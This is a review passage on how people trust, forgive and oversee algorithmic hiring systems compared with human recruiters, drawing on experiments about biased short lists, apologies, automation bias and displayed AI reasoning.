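Neither of the −0.04 figures differs significantly from zero. The comparison is between studies, though, and the studies in which people worked with an algorithm may have differed in other ways. Reactions were also slightly less negative among human resources professionals (−0.07) than among applicants (−0.14), but with only nine samples of professionals, the difference could easily be due to chance.

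Reactions to algorithms did not differ significantly between the personnel tasks of assessing interviews, screening applications and guiding careers. This is some evidence against the idea that reactions depend on how much human skill a task seems to need, but all three tasks may seem to need a lot of it.

Keeping a human involved does not always reassure people. In another experiment by Newman and colleagues, 189 people read about a company setting annual bonuses. They found the process less fair when an algorithm set the bonuses than when a human team did, even if the team could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10%. They found it fairer if the team decided and could consult the algorithm. Being able to make small adjustments won over the users in Dietvorst's follow-up work, but employees gain no control when someone else adjusts their bonuses.

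In personnel studies, the people who work with the algorithm mind it least. Research on consumers seems to show the opposite. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice if they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated human and AI advice about equally as bystanders. The two results could both be explained by who bears the consequences. Consumers who follow bad health advice suffer for it, while a manager who follows a bad recommendation passes much of the harm on to an applicant. Consistent with this explanation, the preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

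Most participants in these experiments read about a company or imagined themselves in a situation, and nobody decided anything about them. Newman and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment. Students prepared for a video interview that they believed an algorithm or a professional would score, with the best candidates going on a list for future opportunities. Students again found the algorithm less fair.

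### Reasons to prefer a machine's judgment

People who have faced prejudice have reason to want an unprejudiced judge. Even in Lee's experiment, some participants said that an algorithm would treat every CV the same way, without favouritism. In an online experiment, unemployed women choosing an evaluator for their employment chances were more likely to pick an algorithm if the alternative was a man than if it was a woman. Rieger and colleagues' participants also preferred machines to an experienced colleague when they imagined being assessed for a loan. Koch-Bayram (2023), in *Algorithms in personnel selection*, describes the evidence on employees' reactions as mixed, with negative findings more prominent.

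Treating everyone the same conflicts to some extent with considering individual circumstances. An algorithm that applies one rule to everyone cannot favour the manager's friends, but it may also give no credit to someone who studied while caring for a sick parent. Whether people worry more about favouritism or about having their circumstances ignored probably depends on how they expect a human to decide. Someone who expects a sympathetic manager has more to lose from a fixed rule than someone who expects a prejudiced manager.

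Learning how an algorithm compares with human decision-makers can raise or lower people's trust in it. *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* (Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,382 people. When participants learned that an algorithm led to the hiring of more women or racial minorities than human recruiters did, they saw it as having more ability, benevolence and integrity, and were more willing to adopt it and follow its recommendations. When they learned that it led to fewer such hires, the opposite happened.

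Participants rated the algorithm's ability more highly even though they learned whom it hired, not how well those people worked. They may have reasoned that human recruiters overlook good candidates from these groups, so a system that hires more of them must be better at spotting talent. Or they may have approved of the result and therefore rated everything about the algorithm more highly. An experiment that gave participants separate information about fairness and job performance could distinguish these possibilities.

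It is also easier for an employer to count how many women two methods would select from the same applicants than to measure how accurate the methods are. It can do the count as soon as it has the lists, without waiting to see how anyone performs. If people use such counts to judge a system's ability as well as its fairness, they may come to trust or distrust its accuracy on weak evidence.

### Social content or difficulty of checking?

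Unlike alarms, hiring decisions concern people and have results that are hard to check. To find out which difference affects trust, researchers would need to vary the two separately, as in these examples.

| | Every result becomes known | Results for rejected cases stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| About things | Predict which used pumps will fail, then run them all | Choose which used pumps to keep, and scrap the rest untested |
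| About people | Predict which trainees will pass a test, then test them all | Choose which applicants to hire, and turn the rest away |

Participants would get advice from either a machine or a human expert with the same record. If people prefer the human because the advice is hard to check, that preference should shrink for both pumps and trainees once participants know every result. If they prefer the human because of the decision's social content, they should still prefer the human for trainees after seeing that the machine does just as well.

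In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, which gave quick feedback, people became less willing to use a model after seeing it make errors, whether it forecast students' performance or airline traffic. In Rieger and colleagues' experiments, the preference for a human colleague was smallest for loans, the task most clearly about people. Neither result suggests that people distrust a machine more whenever the subject is a person.

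On the other hand, the capability–personalisation results suggest that people want individual attention even from a decision-maker less capable than the machine. Full feedback would not satisfy an applicant who thinks a machine should not be judging them. The most plausible reading is that the wish for individual treatment gives people a reason to prefer a human, and the lack of feedback keeps them from learning whether the human does any better.

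Researchers would need a large experiment to confirm this. If the preference for a human is about a quarter of a standard deviation, as in personnel studies, they would need about 460 people in each of four groups (machine or human, with or without full feedback) to have an 80% chance of detecting that feedback removes the preference. Comparing decisions about pumps with decisions about people would take more participants. Researchers should also ask about accuracy and fairness separately, since an applicant might learn from the feedback that the machine is accurate and still object to it.

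## What happens to trust when an automated system's choices look biased?

Suppose the manager's software has produced good short lists for months and then starts to pick mostly men, although half the applicants are women. Every man on the list may be able to do the job, so the manager cannot point to a clear mistake the way an operator can when an alarm misses an overheating reactor. The manager may still doubt the software's integrity.

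Research on alarms and target detectors is mostly about failures of ability. If its usual predictions also held in hiring, people would lose more trust in biased software than in an equally biased human, and an apology would restore less trust in the software. Langer, König and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, expected both results. They found that an apology did restore less trust in the software, but that people lost more trust in the human.

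### Twelve lists of applicants

Participants in this online experiment played human resources staff at a large German insurance company that was hiring trainees. In each of 12 rounds, they received a list of six to eight applicants, which either a colleague or an automated system had supposedly picked from a larger pool. Each applicant had an AI-generated photograph, a surname, an age, a school grade, some work experience and a few strengths. Participants judged the list against a job description and the company's goals of customer satisfaction, innovation and diversity. They could look up statistics on the whole pool, including the share of women, before accepting or rejecting the list.

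In rounds 5 to 8, most of the people on the lists were men, although about as many women as men had applied. Before round 9, participants read a message that acknowledged the imbalance, apologised and said the problem was solved. At the start, the researchers had told 53 of the 121 participants that their source usually did good work but that errors were always possible.

Participants rated the source's ability, integrity and benevolence from 1 to 7, as well as their trust in it. The integrity items covered whether its decisions were unbiased and objective, and a typical trust item was whether participants would strongly rely on it.

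After the first list, people trusted the colleague more than the system, by about 0.8 standard deviations. They rated the system about one standard deviation lower on ability, but about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on integrity. These differences cancelled out in the average of ability, integrity and benevolence, so the two sources looked equally trustworthy on that measure.

The biased lists lowered trust in both the colleague and the system, and trust in both rose again from round 9. The table shows how much the source mattered at each stage. The percentages are partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation explained by the source, after excluding variation explained by other factors.

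| Rating | After the first list | Loss in rounds 5–8 | Recovery in rounds 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 15% (colleague higher) | 11% (colleague lost more) | 13% (colleague regained more) |
| Ability | 21% (colleague higher) | 14% (colleague lost more) | 9% (colleague regained more) |
| Integrity | 10% (system higher) | 7% (colleague lost more) | 12% (colleague regained more) |
| Benevolence | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

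What people did with the lists hardly depended on who had made them:

| Lists accepted | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–8 | Rounds 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the colleague | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| From the system | 69% | 28% | 69% |

Langer and colleagues suggest that the differences in trust were too small to affect behaviour, partly because the system's lower ability and higher integrity had opposite effects. A simpler explanation is that participants could see the whole list before they decided. An operator must decide whether to act on an alarm without knowing if it is right, so the decision depends on trust. But someone who sees a list of seven men and one woman, and knows that diversity is one of the stated goals, can reject it without any opinion of its source.

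### How the results compare with research on monitors

From the start, people trusted the colleague more than the machine and rated the colleague's ability higher. This contradicts the idea that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. But it agrees with experiments by Rieger and colleagues, in which people trusted an experienced colleague more than a machine even for measuring images. Lower initial trust in machines is therefore not limited to decisions about people.

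The loss of trust is more surprising, because biased lists lowered trust in the person more than in the machine. In the experiments by Rieger and colleagues, an obvious error lowered trust in both by similar amounts. If both results are right, people are more lenient toward a machine than toward a person when the fault is bias, but not when it is an obvious error.

The weaker recovery of trust in the system fits the usual prediction that people are slower to forgive a machine, but it is limited evidence that they are. People had lost less trust in the system, so they had less to regain, and acceptance returned to its earlier level for both sources. To show that people forgive the machine more slowly, researchers would need to compare what share of the lost trust came back, or start with groups that had lost the same amount.

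In the experiment, trust was also related to perceived integrity, though less strongly than to perceived ability. The published correlations imply that among people with the same kind of source, trust correlated at about 0.65 with ability ratings and 0.42 with integrity ratings. When both sources are combined across all 12 rounds, the correlations are 0.70 for ability and only 0.17 for integrity. The integrity figure is lower because people thought the system more impartial but trusted it less.

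### Two meanings of consistency

Langer and colleagues conclude that people expect monitoring systems to be consistent and highly able, but carry over only the expectation of consistency to hiring software. The ability ratings support the claim about ability well. The claim about consistency is harder to assess because the word can mean two things.

People may expect a machine to be consistent in the sense that it does the same thing every time. This expectation can explain why trust recovered weakly, since people may doubt that an apology will change how a program works. It cannot easily explain why trust fell only a little, because if software always does the same thing and has just produced four lists of men, the fifth list will be no better. Madhavan and Wiegmann used the same reasoning to explain why people should find a machine's errors harder to forgive.

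Consistency could also mean that a machine holds every applicant to the same standard. Someone who believes it does may attribute a mostly male list to chance or to the men's qualifications, and so lose little trust. This interpretation fits the ratings better because the integrity items were about bias and objectivity, not whether the next list would resemble the last.

An easy direct test would be to ask participants, after round 8 and again after the apology, how many of the next ten lists they expect to contain mostly men. If people expect a machine to repeat itself, their first estimate should be higher for the system than for the colleague, and the apology should lower it less. If they instead think the system is impartial, their first estimate should be lower for the system.

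### Did people just have less trust to lose?

Trust in the system started lower, so it had less room to fall. Langer and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it may well explain part of the difference for trust and ability. It cannot explain the result for integrity, where the system started with the higher rating but lost less. It also doesn't easily explain the combined score for ability, integrity and benevolence, which started level for the two sources and then fell further for the colleague.

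People may instead have blamed the colleague for a prejudice that they did not think a program could have, which would explain why perceived integrity held steady for the system in particular. The experiment included no questions about motives, so evidence for this explanation has to come from elsewhere.

The company had named diversity as a goal, so a source that kept producing lists of men was bad at the job as well as possibly unfair. That may be why the biased lists also affected ability ratings, as hiring outcomes did in the experiments by Arnestad and colleagues. A biased list therefore probably makes people doubt the system's ability, as a missed alarm does, as well as its fairness.

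### A warning that made things worse

The researchers expected a warning about errors to lower trust in the system at first but reduce the later loss of trust, because people prepared for errors should be less disappointed by them. The warning made no significant difference to ratings of the first list. After the biased lists, people who had been warned lost more trust than people who had not, and they regained more after the apology. In the last four rounds, the warned group accepted 74% of the system's lists, compared with 62% for the unwarned group.

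Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that the warning made the system seem less consistent, so people took both its bias and its improvement as real changes. If so, a general warning that errors are possible works differently from the explanations that raised trust in the soldier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, because it gives people no reason to excuse an error.

But this is the least secure result in the experiment. Only 25 people in the final sample had received the warning and worked with the system. The difference in acceptance was statistically significant, but the reported figures imply that the test treated each person's four decisions as if they came from four different people. The two groups had also differed slightly before any bias appeared, at 71% and 65%.

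The way the researchers chose their final sample adds to the doubt. They recruited 211 people and excluded 90:

| Reason for exclusion | People |
|---|---|
| Misremembered whether they had received the warning | 44 |
| Misremembered whether a human or a system had made the lists | 30 |
| Did not follow the instructions | 10 |
| Had technical problems | 3 |
| Did not remember any mostly male lists | 3 |

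Dropping people who paid no attention is reasonable, but what people remember can depend on how they reacted. Someone who lost a lot of trust in the system may be more likely to remember, or imagine, having heard that it could err. Excluding people who misremembered would then keep the strongest reactions in the warned group and remove them from the unwarned group, which could produce the reported effect even if the warning did nothing. When the researchers put the 77 people with memory errors back in, the difference between colleague and system stayed much the same, but most effects of the warning were no longer significant.

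The main result has limits. Of the final participants, 93% studied psychology, 79% were women, and only about a quarter had any experience of selecting applicants. Real hiring managers might react more strongly, since a biased list could lead to a lawsuit. The materials didn't give the colleague's gender, so participants who pictured a man may have found lists favoring men more suspicious from him than from a machine. Everyone also saw the same bias, against women, and most participants were women.

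### One biased list, and a human working with a machine

Employers often have a person work with the software instead of leaving the choice to either alone. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, König and colleagues, 2023), by a team that overlaps with the first, compared support from a human resources employee, an automated system, and an employee working with an automated system. Its first experiment involved choosing which applicants to invite to the next selection stage, and its second involved choosing employees for a bonus.

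Each participant saw a single list of 12 people, which was either balanced or mostly male. They accepted or rejected it and rated their trust in its source from 1 to 5. The published regression results imply these averages:

| Task and list | Human | System | Human and system together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, balanced | 2.92 | 2.20 | 2.93 |
| Hiring, mostly male | 2.46 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| Bonuses, balanced | 3.35 | 2.80 | 3.45 |
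| Bonuses, mostly male | 2.80 | 2.38 | 3.06 |

People trusted the system least in both tasks. The researchers had expected the reverse for bonuses, because these seem to call for fixed rules. People trusted the human and system together about as much as the human alone, although nobody told them what the human did. An employer could therefore raise trust in a system by mentioning that an employee works with it, even if that employee only presses a button.

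The mostly male list lowered trust in every column. In both experiments, the drop was somewhat smaller for the system than for the human (0.26 against 0.46 points for hiring, and 0.42 against 0.55 for bonuses), as expected from the results for 12 lists. But these gaps could easily be due to chance. For hiring, the estimated gap was 0.20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to 0.85. To detect a gap that small reliably, the researchers would have needed roughly 600 people in each group, and they had about 30. Kares and colleagues found no evidence that people forgive a biased machine more readily than a biased human, but their experiments were too small to provide evidence against that idea.

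The impartiality ratings followed different patterns in the two tasks. In the bonus task, the mostly male list lowered the human's rating by 0.67 points and left the system's almost unchanged. In the hiring task, it left the human's rating unchanged and lowered the system's by 0.36 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. Kares and colleagues suggest that people may respond differently to human and machine bias only after seeing several biased lists, since a single one could be a coincidence.

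People did respond to the bias by rejecting more of the mostly male lists. Going by the published percentages, they rejected 45% of the mostly male lists and 31% of the balanced ones in the hiring task, and 38% and 12% in the bonus task. The researchers report that the type of list had no significant effect on rejections, but because of how they set up their analysis, this test covered only the people with human support. When all three kinds of support are combined, the difference in the bonus task is much too large to be explained by chance, while the difference in the hiring task remains uncertain.

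Trust did not clearly fall most or least when a biased list came from a human and a system together. It might have fallen most because neither partner had caught the problem, or least because two sources seem unlikely to share a prejudice. Rejections rose most for this kind of support, by 26 percentage points for hiring and 31 for bonuses, but each figure is based on about 50 people.

### Failing, breaking a promise and being selfish

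A biased list is both poor work and unfair. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried to separate the two by staging failures of ability, integrity and benevolence that cost people the same amount of money. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) describes the game they used.

The participant plays a banker and lends money to a partner, the runner, who is either a human or a robot. The runner steers through a virtual maze, collects boxes that earn money, and then sends some of it back. Participants start with $50 of real money in the laboratory or $25 online. The runner does well in the first two rounds, fails in the third and fourth, and does well again in the fifth. In each bad round, the banker gets back only half of the loan.

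| Type of failure | What the runner does in rounds 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| Ability | Bumps into buildings and wanders off to places without boxes |
| Integrity | Collects as many boxes as before but returns less than promised |
| Benevolence | Collects mainly red boxes, whose earnings only the runner can keep |

The runner's moves are all recorded, so the human and the robot behave identically. If people hold machines to a higher standard of skill and humans to a higher standard of honesty, the robot should lose more trust than the human for bumping into buildings, and the human should lose more for breaking a promise.

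The team's results do not consistently show this pattern. *Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions* (2021) tested only a runner who returned too little for no visible reason, and found no significant difference between human and robot. In a later laboratory experiment that Alarcon reports, the robot lost more perceived trustworthiness than the human after failures of ability and after selfish choices, but both lost the same amount after a broken promise. In an online version, the human lost more overall, though again the two did not differ after broken promises.

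The smallest of these experiments had different results from the others. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues paired 44 people with a human or a small humanoid robot. Ratings did not clearly differ between the human and robot partners. People may have thought the robot less honest than the human after it failed at the task, and more honest after it broke a promise, but this pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. After a failure of any kind, people lent more money to the robot than to the human. All these results are tentative because the six groups had only about seven people each. The robot also sat on the participant's desk, where it moved and spoke, while the human partner was in another room, so the partners differed in more than whether they were human.

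The pattern looks clearer for feelings than for behaviour in more recent data. *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) found that people rated humans and robots differently on all three qualities, but found no difference in how people acted. In *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), failures of ability reduced people's positive feelings more when the partner was a robot, while broken promises and selfish choices reduced them more when the partner was a human. This would fit with people being disappointed by a machine that doesn't work but feeling betrayed only by a person.

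In these games the banker loses money, whereas in hiring a manager with a biased list loses little and the rejected women lose a chance at a job. It is also odd for a robot to keep money, since it has no use for it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the type of failure can matter than of how people will react to discrimination.

### Why a biased machine may provoke less anger

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on discrimination. In eight studies, people read about hiring practices that discriminated by gender, and the researchers varied whether an algorithm or a human was responsible. People were less morally outraged when it was an algorithm. The studies included more than 3,900 people in the United States, Canada and Norway, according to Gaskell's *We’re More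 Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*.

Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less angry when an algorithm turns women away than when a manager does because they don't think an algorithm can have motives. They infer that the manager is prejudiced. Two other findings support this explanation. Bigman and colleagues report that a company also gets less credit for reducing inequality when it does so with an algorithm. If people simply liked algorithms better, they should have given the company more credit. Outrage at a discriminatory algorithm also rose when people learned that its programmers were men at a company known for sexism, because they could then suspect the programmers of a motive.

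Ignorance of AI does not seem to be the reason. In one of the studies, with more than 150 technology workers in Norway, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination.

Other researchers think that people may not notice the discrimination. Bonezzi and Ostinelli reported in 2021 that people are less likely to regard a gap between men and women, or between racial groups, as biased when an algorithm produced it. They argue that people expect an algorithm to apply its rules regardless of whom it is judging. Jago and Laurin concluded in 2022 that people assume algorithms discriminate less than humans do. The belief that algorithms ignore individual circumstances can therefore make software seem fair when it judges many people, even though the same belief makes it seem cold when it judges one applicant.

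These explanations apply at different points. Someone who sees a list of men has to notice the imbalance, decide whether it is unfair, and then decide whom to blame. In the experiments by Kares and colleagues, 91% of people with a mostly male list for hiring correctly reported that it was unbalanced. If Bonezzi and Ostinelli are right, people are less likely to judge the list unfair when a machine made it. If Bigman and colleagues are right, people may agree that the machine's list is unfair and still be less angry about it.

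If people don't think a gap is unfair, an employer should show them evidence about how the software treats similar men and women. If they see the unfairness but blame nobody, the employer should tell them who chose the software, supplied its data and approved its use.

Less anger also doesn't have to mean more trust. A driver stops trusting a faulty fuel gauge without being outraged by it, and in principle people could replace a biased program without resenting it. The ratings reported by Langer and colleagues suggest that people only partly react this way, since trust in the system fell, but by less than trust in the human colleague.

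If blame depends on motive, it is reasonable to blame a program less than a prejudiced manager. But the harm to rejected applicants is the same, and it could be larger if many employers use the same program. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by its algorithm than for discrimination by an employee. They warn that this could weaken collective efforts against discrimination. A company that replaced biased recruiters with equally biased software might therefore face fewer complaints without being any fairer.

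The assumption that machines are impartial can also lead people to seek them out. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues found that people were more willing to have an algorithm make medical decisions when inequality seemed a threat. People who turn to software for this reason have the most to lose if it has learned the prejudice they hoped to avoid.

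How human a machine seems may also affect whether people suspect a motive. In number-guessing experiments by de Visser and colleagues, which Alarcon and colleagues summarise, people lost less trust in an unreliable adviser if it seemed more human. But IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* describes a study in which 50 people talked and made joint decisions with a humanoid robot, and human-like expression made its errors seem worse. The expressive robot's errors came across as social offences, while the same errors from an unexpressive robot seemed mechanical. Researchers at George Mason University suggest that people's brains responded as though a social partner had let them down. Neither study was about discrimination, but people may be less forgiving of a hiring assistant that chats warmly with managers than of a plain ranking program.

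### Can an apology repair trust after bias?

It is unclear whether the apology in the experiment by Langer and colleagues restored people's trust. People went back to accepting lists as often as before, but the lists stopped favouring men at the same time as the apology. Like the robot experiment by Naderi and colleagues, the experiment also had no comparison group without an apology. Separating the effect of the apology from that of the fairer lists would take one group that received balanced lists without an apology, and another that received an apology followed by more lists favouring men.

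The message was also vague. It said "we apologize" and that the problem was solved, but not who "we" were or what had changed. Langer and colleagues point out that participants may have thought the colleague had received training, or that developers had repaired the system. These are different reasons for trust. A manager can ask developers to run the old applications through the new version and count the women on the lists, but it is much harder to check whether a colleague has stopped being prejudiced.

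This could make bias easier to repair in a machine than in a person, but the ratings showed the opposite. People may believe that humans learn from their mistakes, which would help the colleague, but they may also see prejudice as part of someone's character, which would hurt the colleague. The first belief seems to have had more influence in this experiment, perhaps because participants had seen only four biased lists and a polite message.

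An explanation may restore more trust if it describes a failure as a mistake rather than a decision. In a simulated military mission, a human or robotic partner led participants into danger, then said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation restored ratings of the partner's ability, integrity and benevolence, while the second restored only ratings of ability. The results did not depend on whether the partner was a human or a robot.

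If the developers of a biased hiring system say it learned from the records of a company that mostly hired men, the bias sounds like an error they failed to detect. If they say they knew about the bias but judged the system accurate enough to use, it sounds like a choice. The mission experiment suggests that managers who hear the second explanation may come to trust the system's competence again without trusting its fairness, even if by then its lists are the same in both cases.

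## Can the people in charge notice biased recommendations and resist them?

To correct a bias in software's recommendations, a reviewer must notice it and then act on it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study reviewers, as is done with alarms. The reviewer is the detector, the signal is an error in the software's output, and response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error.

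Suppose a reviewer flags 40% of unfair short lists and 10% of fair ones. After a training course, the reviewer flags 60% of the unfair lists but also 22% of the fair ones. Sensitivity (d′) is still about 1.03, so the course has made the reviewer more suspicious but no better at telling unfair lists from fair ones.

The proposal covers both inaccurate and unfair outputs. If software recommends someone without a nursing licence for a nursing job, a reviewer can spot the error by checking the CV. Langer and colleagues point out that a reviewer also has to choose a standard of fairness to detect unfairness.

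*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) includes an example in which ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the software invites three of the women and four of the men. The software's maker has promised that no group's selection rate will be less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the list fails this test, but the employer may still think it fair. The employer would have a point, because four to three is the most even way to split seven invitations, so no list of seven could pass.

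### How much can one list show?

Suppose a manager receives a list of seven people chosen from equal numbers of equally qualified men and women. If each place is equally likely to go to a man or a woman, there are 128 equally likely ways to fill the list. One way gives seven men, and seven ways give six men and one woman, so a fair process produces a list with six or more men 6.25% of the time (8 in 128). A manager who reads 12 fair lists has a 54% chance of seeing at least one like this.

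Four such lists in a row would be much stronger evidence, because a fair process would produce them about once in 65,000 times (0.0625⁴).

These figures hold only if the lists are independent of one another and the pool is large enough that choosing one man barely changes the odds for the next place. With only ten men and ten women to choose from, the chance of six or more men falls from 6.25% to 2.9%.

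The assumption of equal qualifications matters most. If two-thirds of the best-qualified applicants are men, a process that ignores gender will give about two-thirds of the places to men. It will produce a list with six or more men 26% of the time, and four such lists in a row about once in 200 times. So someone who sees a run of mostly male lists can rule out luck long before they can rule out a difference in qualifications.

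An alarm is much easier to catch out, since one look at the gauge can prove that it missed an overheating reactor.

### Which decisions do people suspect?

*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) measured how people detect gender discrimination in decisions about pay rises. Participants first learned from examples which employees deserved a rise, namely those whose three performance scores averaged more than 3.5. They then reviewed 256 decisions, each with the employee's name, photograph and scores, and flagged any they suspected of bias. In the first study, the company had refused a rise to half of the women who deserved one and given a rise to half of the men who did not.

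People flagged refusals as biased more readily than rises. They were also quicker to suspect bias when a woman lost out or a man benefited than when a man lost out or a woman benefited. Expectations about gender affected response bias, the general readiness to call a decision biased, so they influenced judgments of fair decisions as well as unfair ones. The harm done by a refusal also mainly affected response bias, and only slightly affected sensitivity, the ability to tell biased decisions from fair ones. Reviewers may therefore catch a familiar kind of discrimination partly because they are ready to suspect it everywhere, and miss a less familiar kind.

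These participants had two advantages that most hiring managers lack when choosing from a short list. They knew from a rule exactly what each employee deserved, and the researchers had told them that people had complained about bias.

### Following biased advice about CVs

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what people do without such a warning. In the experiment, 528 people in the United States chose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, they had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded rounds where anyone picked him. To choose mostly white candidates, a participant therefore had to pick both white men and one of the others.

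The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control its bias. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI's recommendations | Share of recommendations that favoured white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| No preference | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate preference for the other group | 26% | 25% |
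| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

People showed almost no preference between groups without the AI, but closely followed its recommendations, whichever group these favoured. For low-status jobs, about 85% followed the most extreme recommendations.

Participants had little chance to detect the bias, though. Each person saw only one round in which the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A random choice of two of the four qualified candidates would produce two white candidates one time in six. And because the candidates were equally good, following the AI was a reasonable way for each person to break a tie, even though their combined choices reproduced the AI's discrimination.

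In the experiment with 12 lists of trainees, by contrast, people rejected nearly three-quarters of the mostly male lists, perhaps because they could see a pattern and compare it with a stated goal. The two experiments differed in other ways, including time pressure and the kind of bias, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

### Does it help to tell people about the bias?

Noticing a bias may not be enough to resist it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers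 told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. They showed no such preference with the fair AI, and they favoured men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, partly because people overrode its recommendations to suit their own preferences.

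Even when either AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. An AI can therefore change which group benefits even if people often ignore its advice.

Money may explain some of this, because the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed. In the hiring task, the generic AI's predictions were more accurate, at 91% against 85%. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. So a reviewer who recognises discrimination may still need permission, or an instruction, to reject it.

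### Trusting the expert but following the algorithm

Recruiters may follow bad advice more often when it comes from the source they say they trust less. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) asked 694 people in France who screen applications at work to compare two CVs, one that matched the job description exactly and one that was clearly weaker. Participants received a recommendation from the head of a recruitment agency, one from an algorithm, or none. Some recommendations favoured the weaker applicant.

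| Advice | Recruiters who ranked the weaker applicant first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice from the expert | 40% |
| Wrong advice from the algorithm | 55.4% |

Recruiters trusted the expert more than the algorithm, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, even when both were wrong. But they were more likely to make the wrong choice when the wrong advice came from the algorithm. Perhaps they suspected that the algorithm had picked up something in the CVs that they had missed.

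Whether algorithms are generally more persuasive than experts is less certain. Compared with correct advice from the same source, wrong advice reduced the better applicant's lead in recruiters' scores by 0.83 points when it came from the algorithm and by 0.44 points when it came from the expert, but the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant. The experiment provides better evidence that trust ratings failed to predict behaviour.

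In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, too, participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor only partly resisted them. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than when they had no AI. They gave their ratings after making their choices, so some may have come to doubt the advice only after following it.

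Recruiters may also underestimate how much they depend on AI. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI. Most felt that they made the decisions, yet many rarely checked the AI's work. One said she could "almost blindly" advance the applicants that a screening bot had approved, but she still felt in control because the bot followed her instructions.

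Several recruiters in one study had AI write the job description, interview questions and scoring guide, then summarise the interviews. If a summary leaves out an applicant's best answer, a manager who reads only the summary has no reason to object. The sample was small and included only recruiters who used AI, so the study cannot show how common these habits are, but it shows that software can influence a decision well before it recommends anyone.

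### Better software and visible reasoning

People may make less effort themselves if an employer tries to solve the problem with more accurate software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dell'Acqua on what he called "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, and with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. This resembles the complacency of operators who stop watching a monitor that seems to work. Recruiters who make less effort may miss bias, because software can be very good at finding qualified people and still favour one group of them.

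Another common suggestion is to show people how the AI reached its answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. For the first 20 applicants, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered most to the correct answer. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct answer.

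| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when only the person knew about personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing about personality fit (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The reasoning made people more likely to agree with the AI even when they had important information that the AI lacked. They still used this information but benefited less from it. "Trust" in the paper's title means this agreement, so the experiment does not show how much trust people would have reported.

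The loss may be slightly smaller than it appears in the bottom row. Visible reasoning also improved decisions a little for the first 20 applicants, so the groups that saw it started from a higher level and had less to gain. The experiment was not about discrimination, but a manager who knows that illness caused a gap in someone's CV has the same kind of private knowledge, and a fluent explanation from the AI could make the manager less likely to use it.

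### When recruiters and software search together

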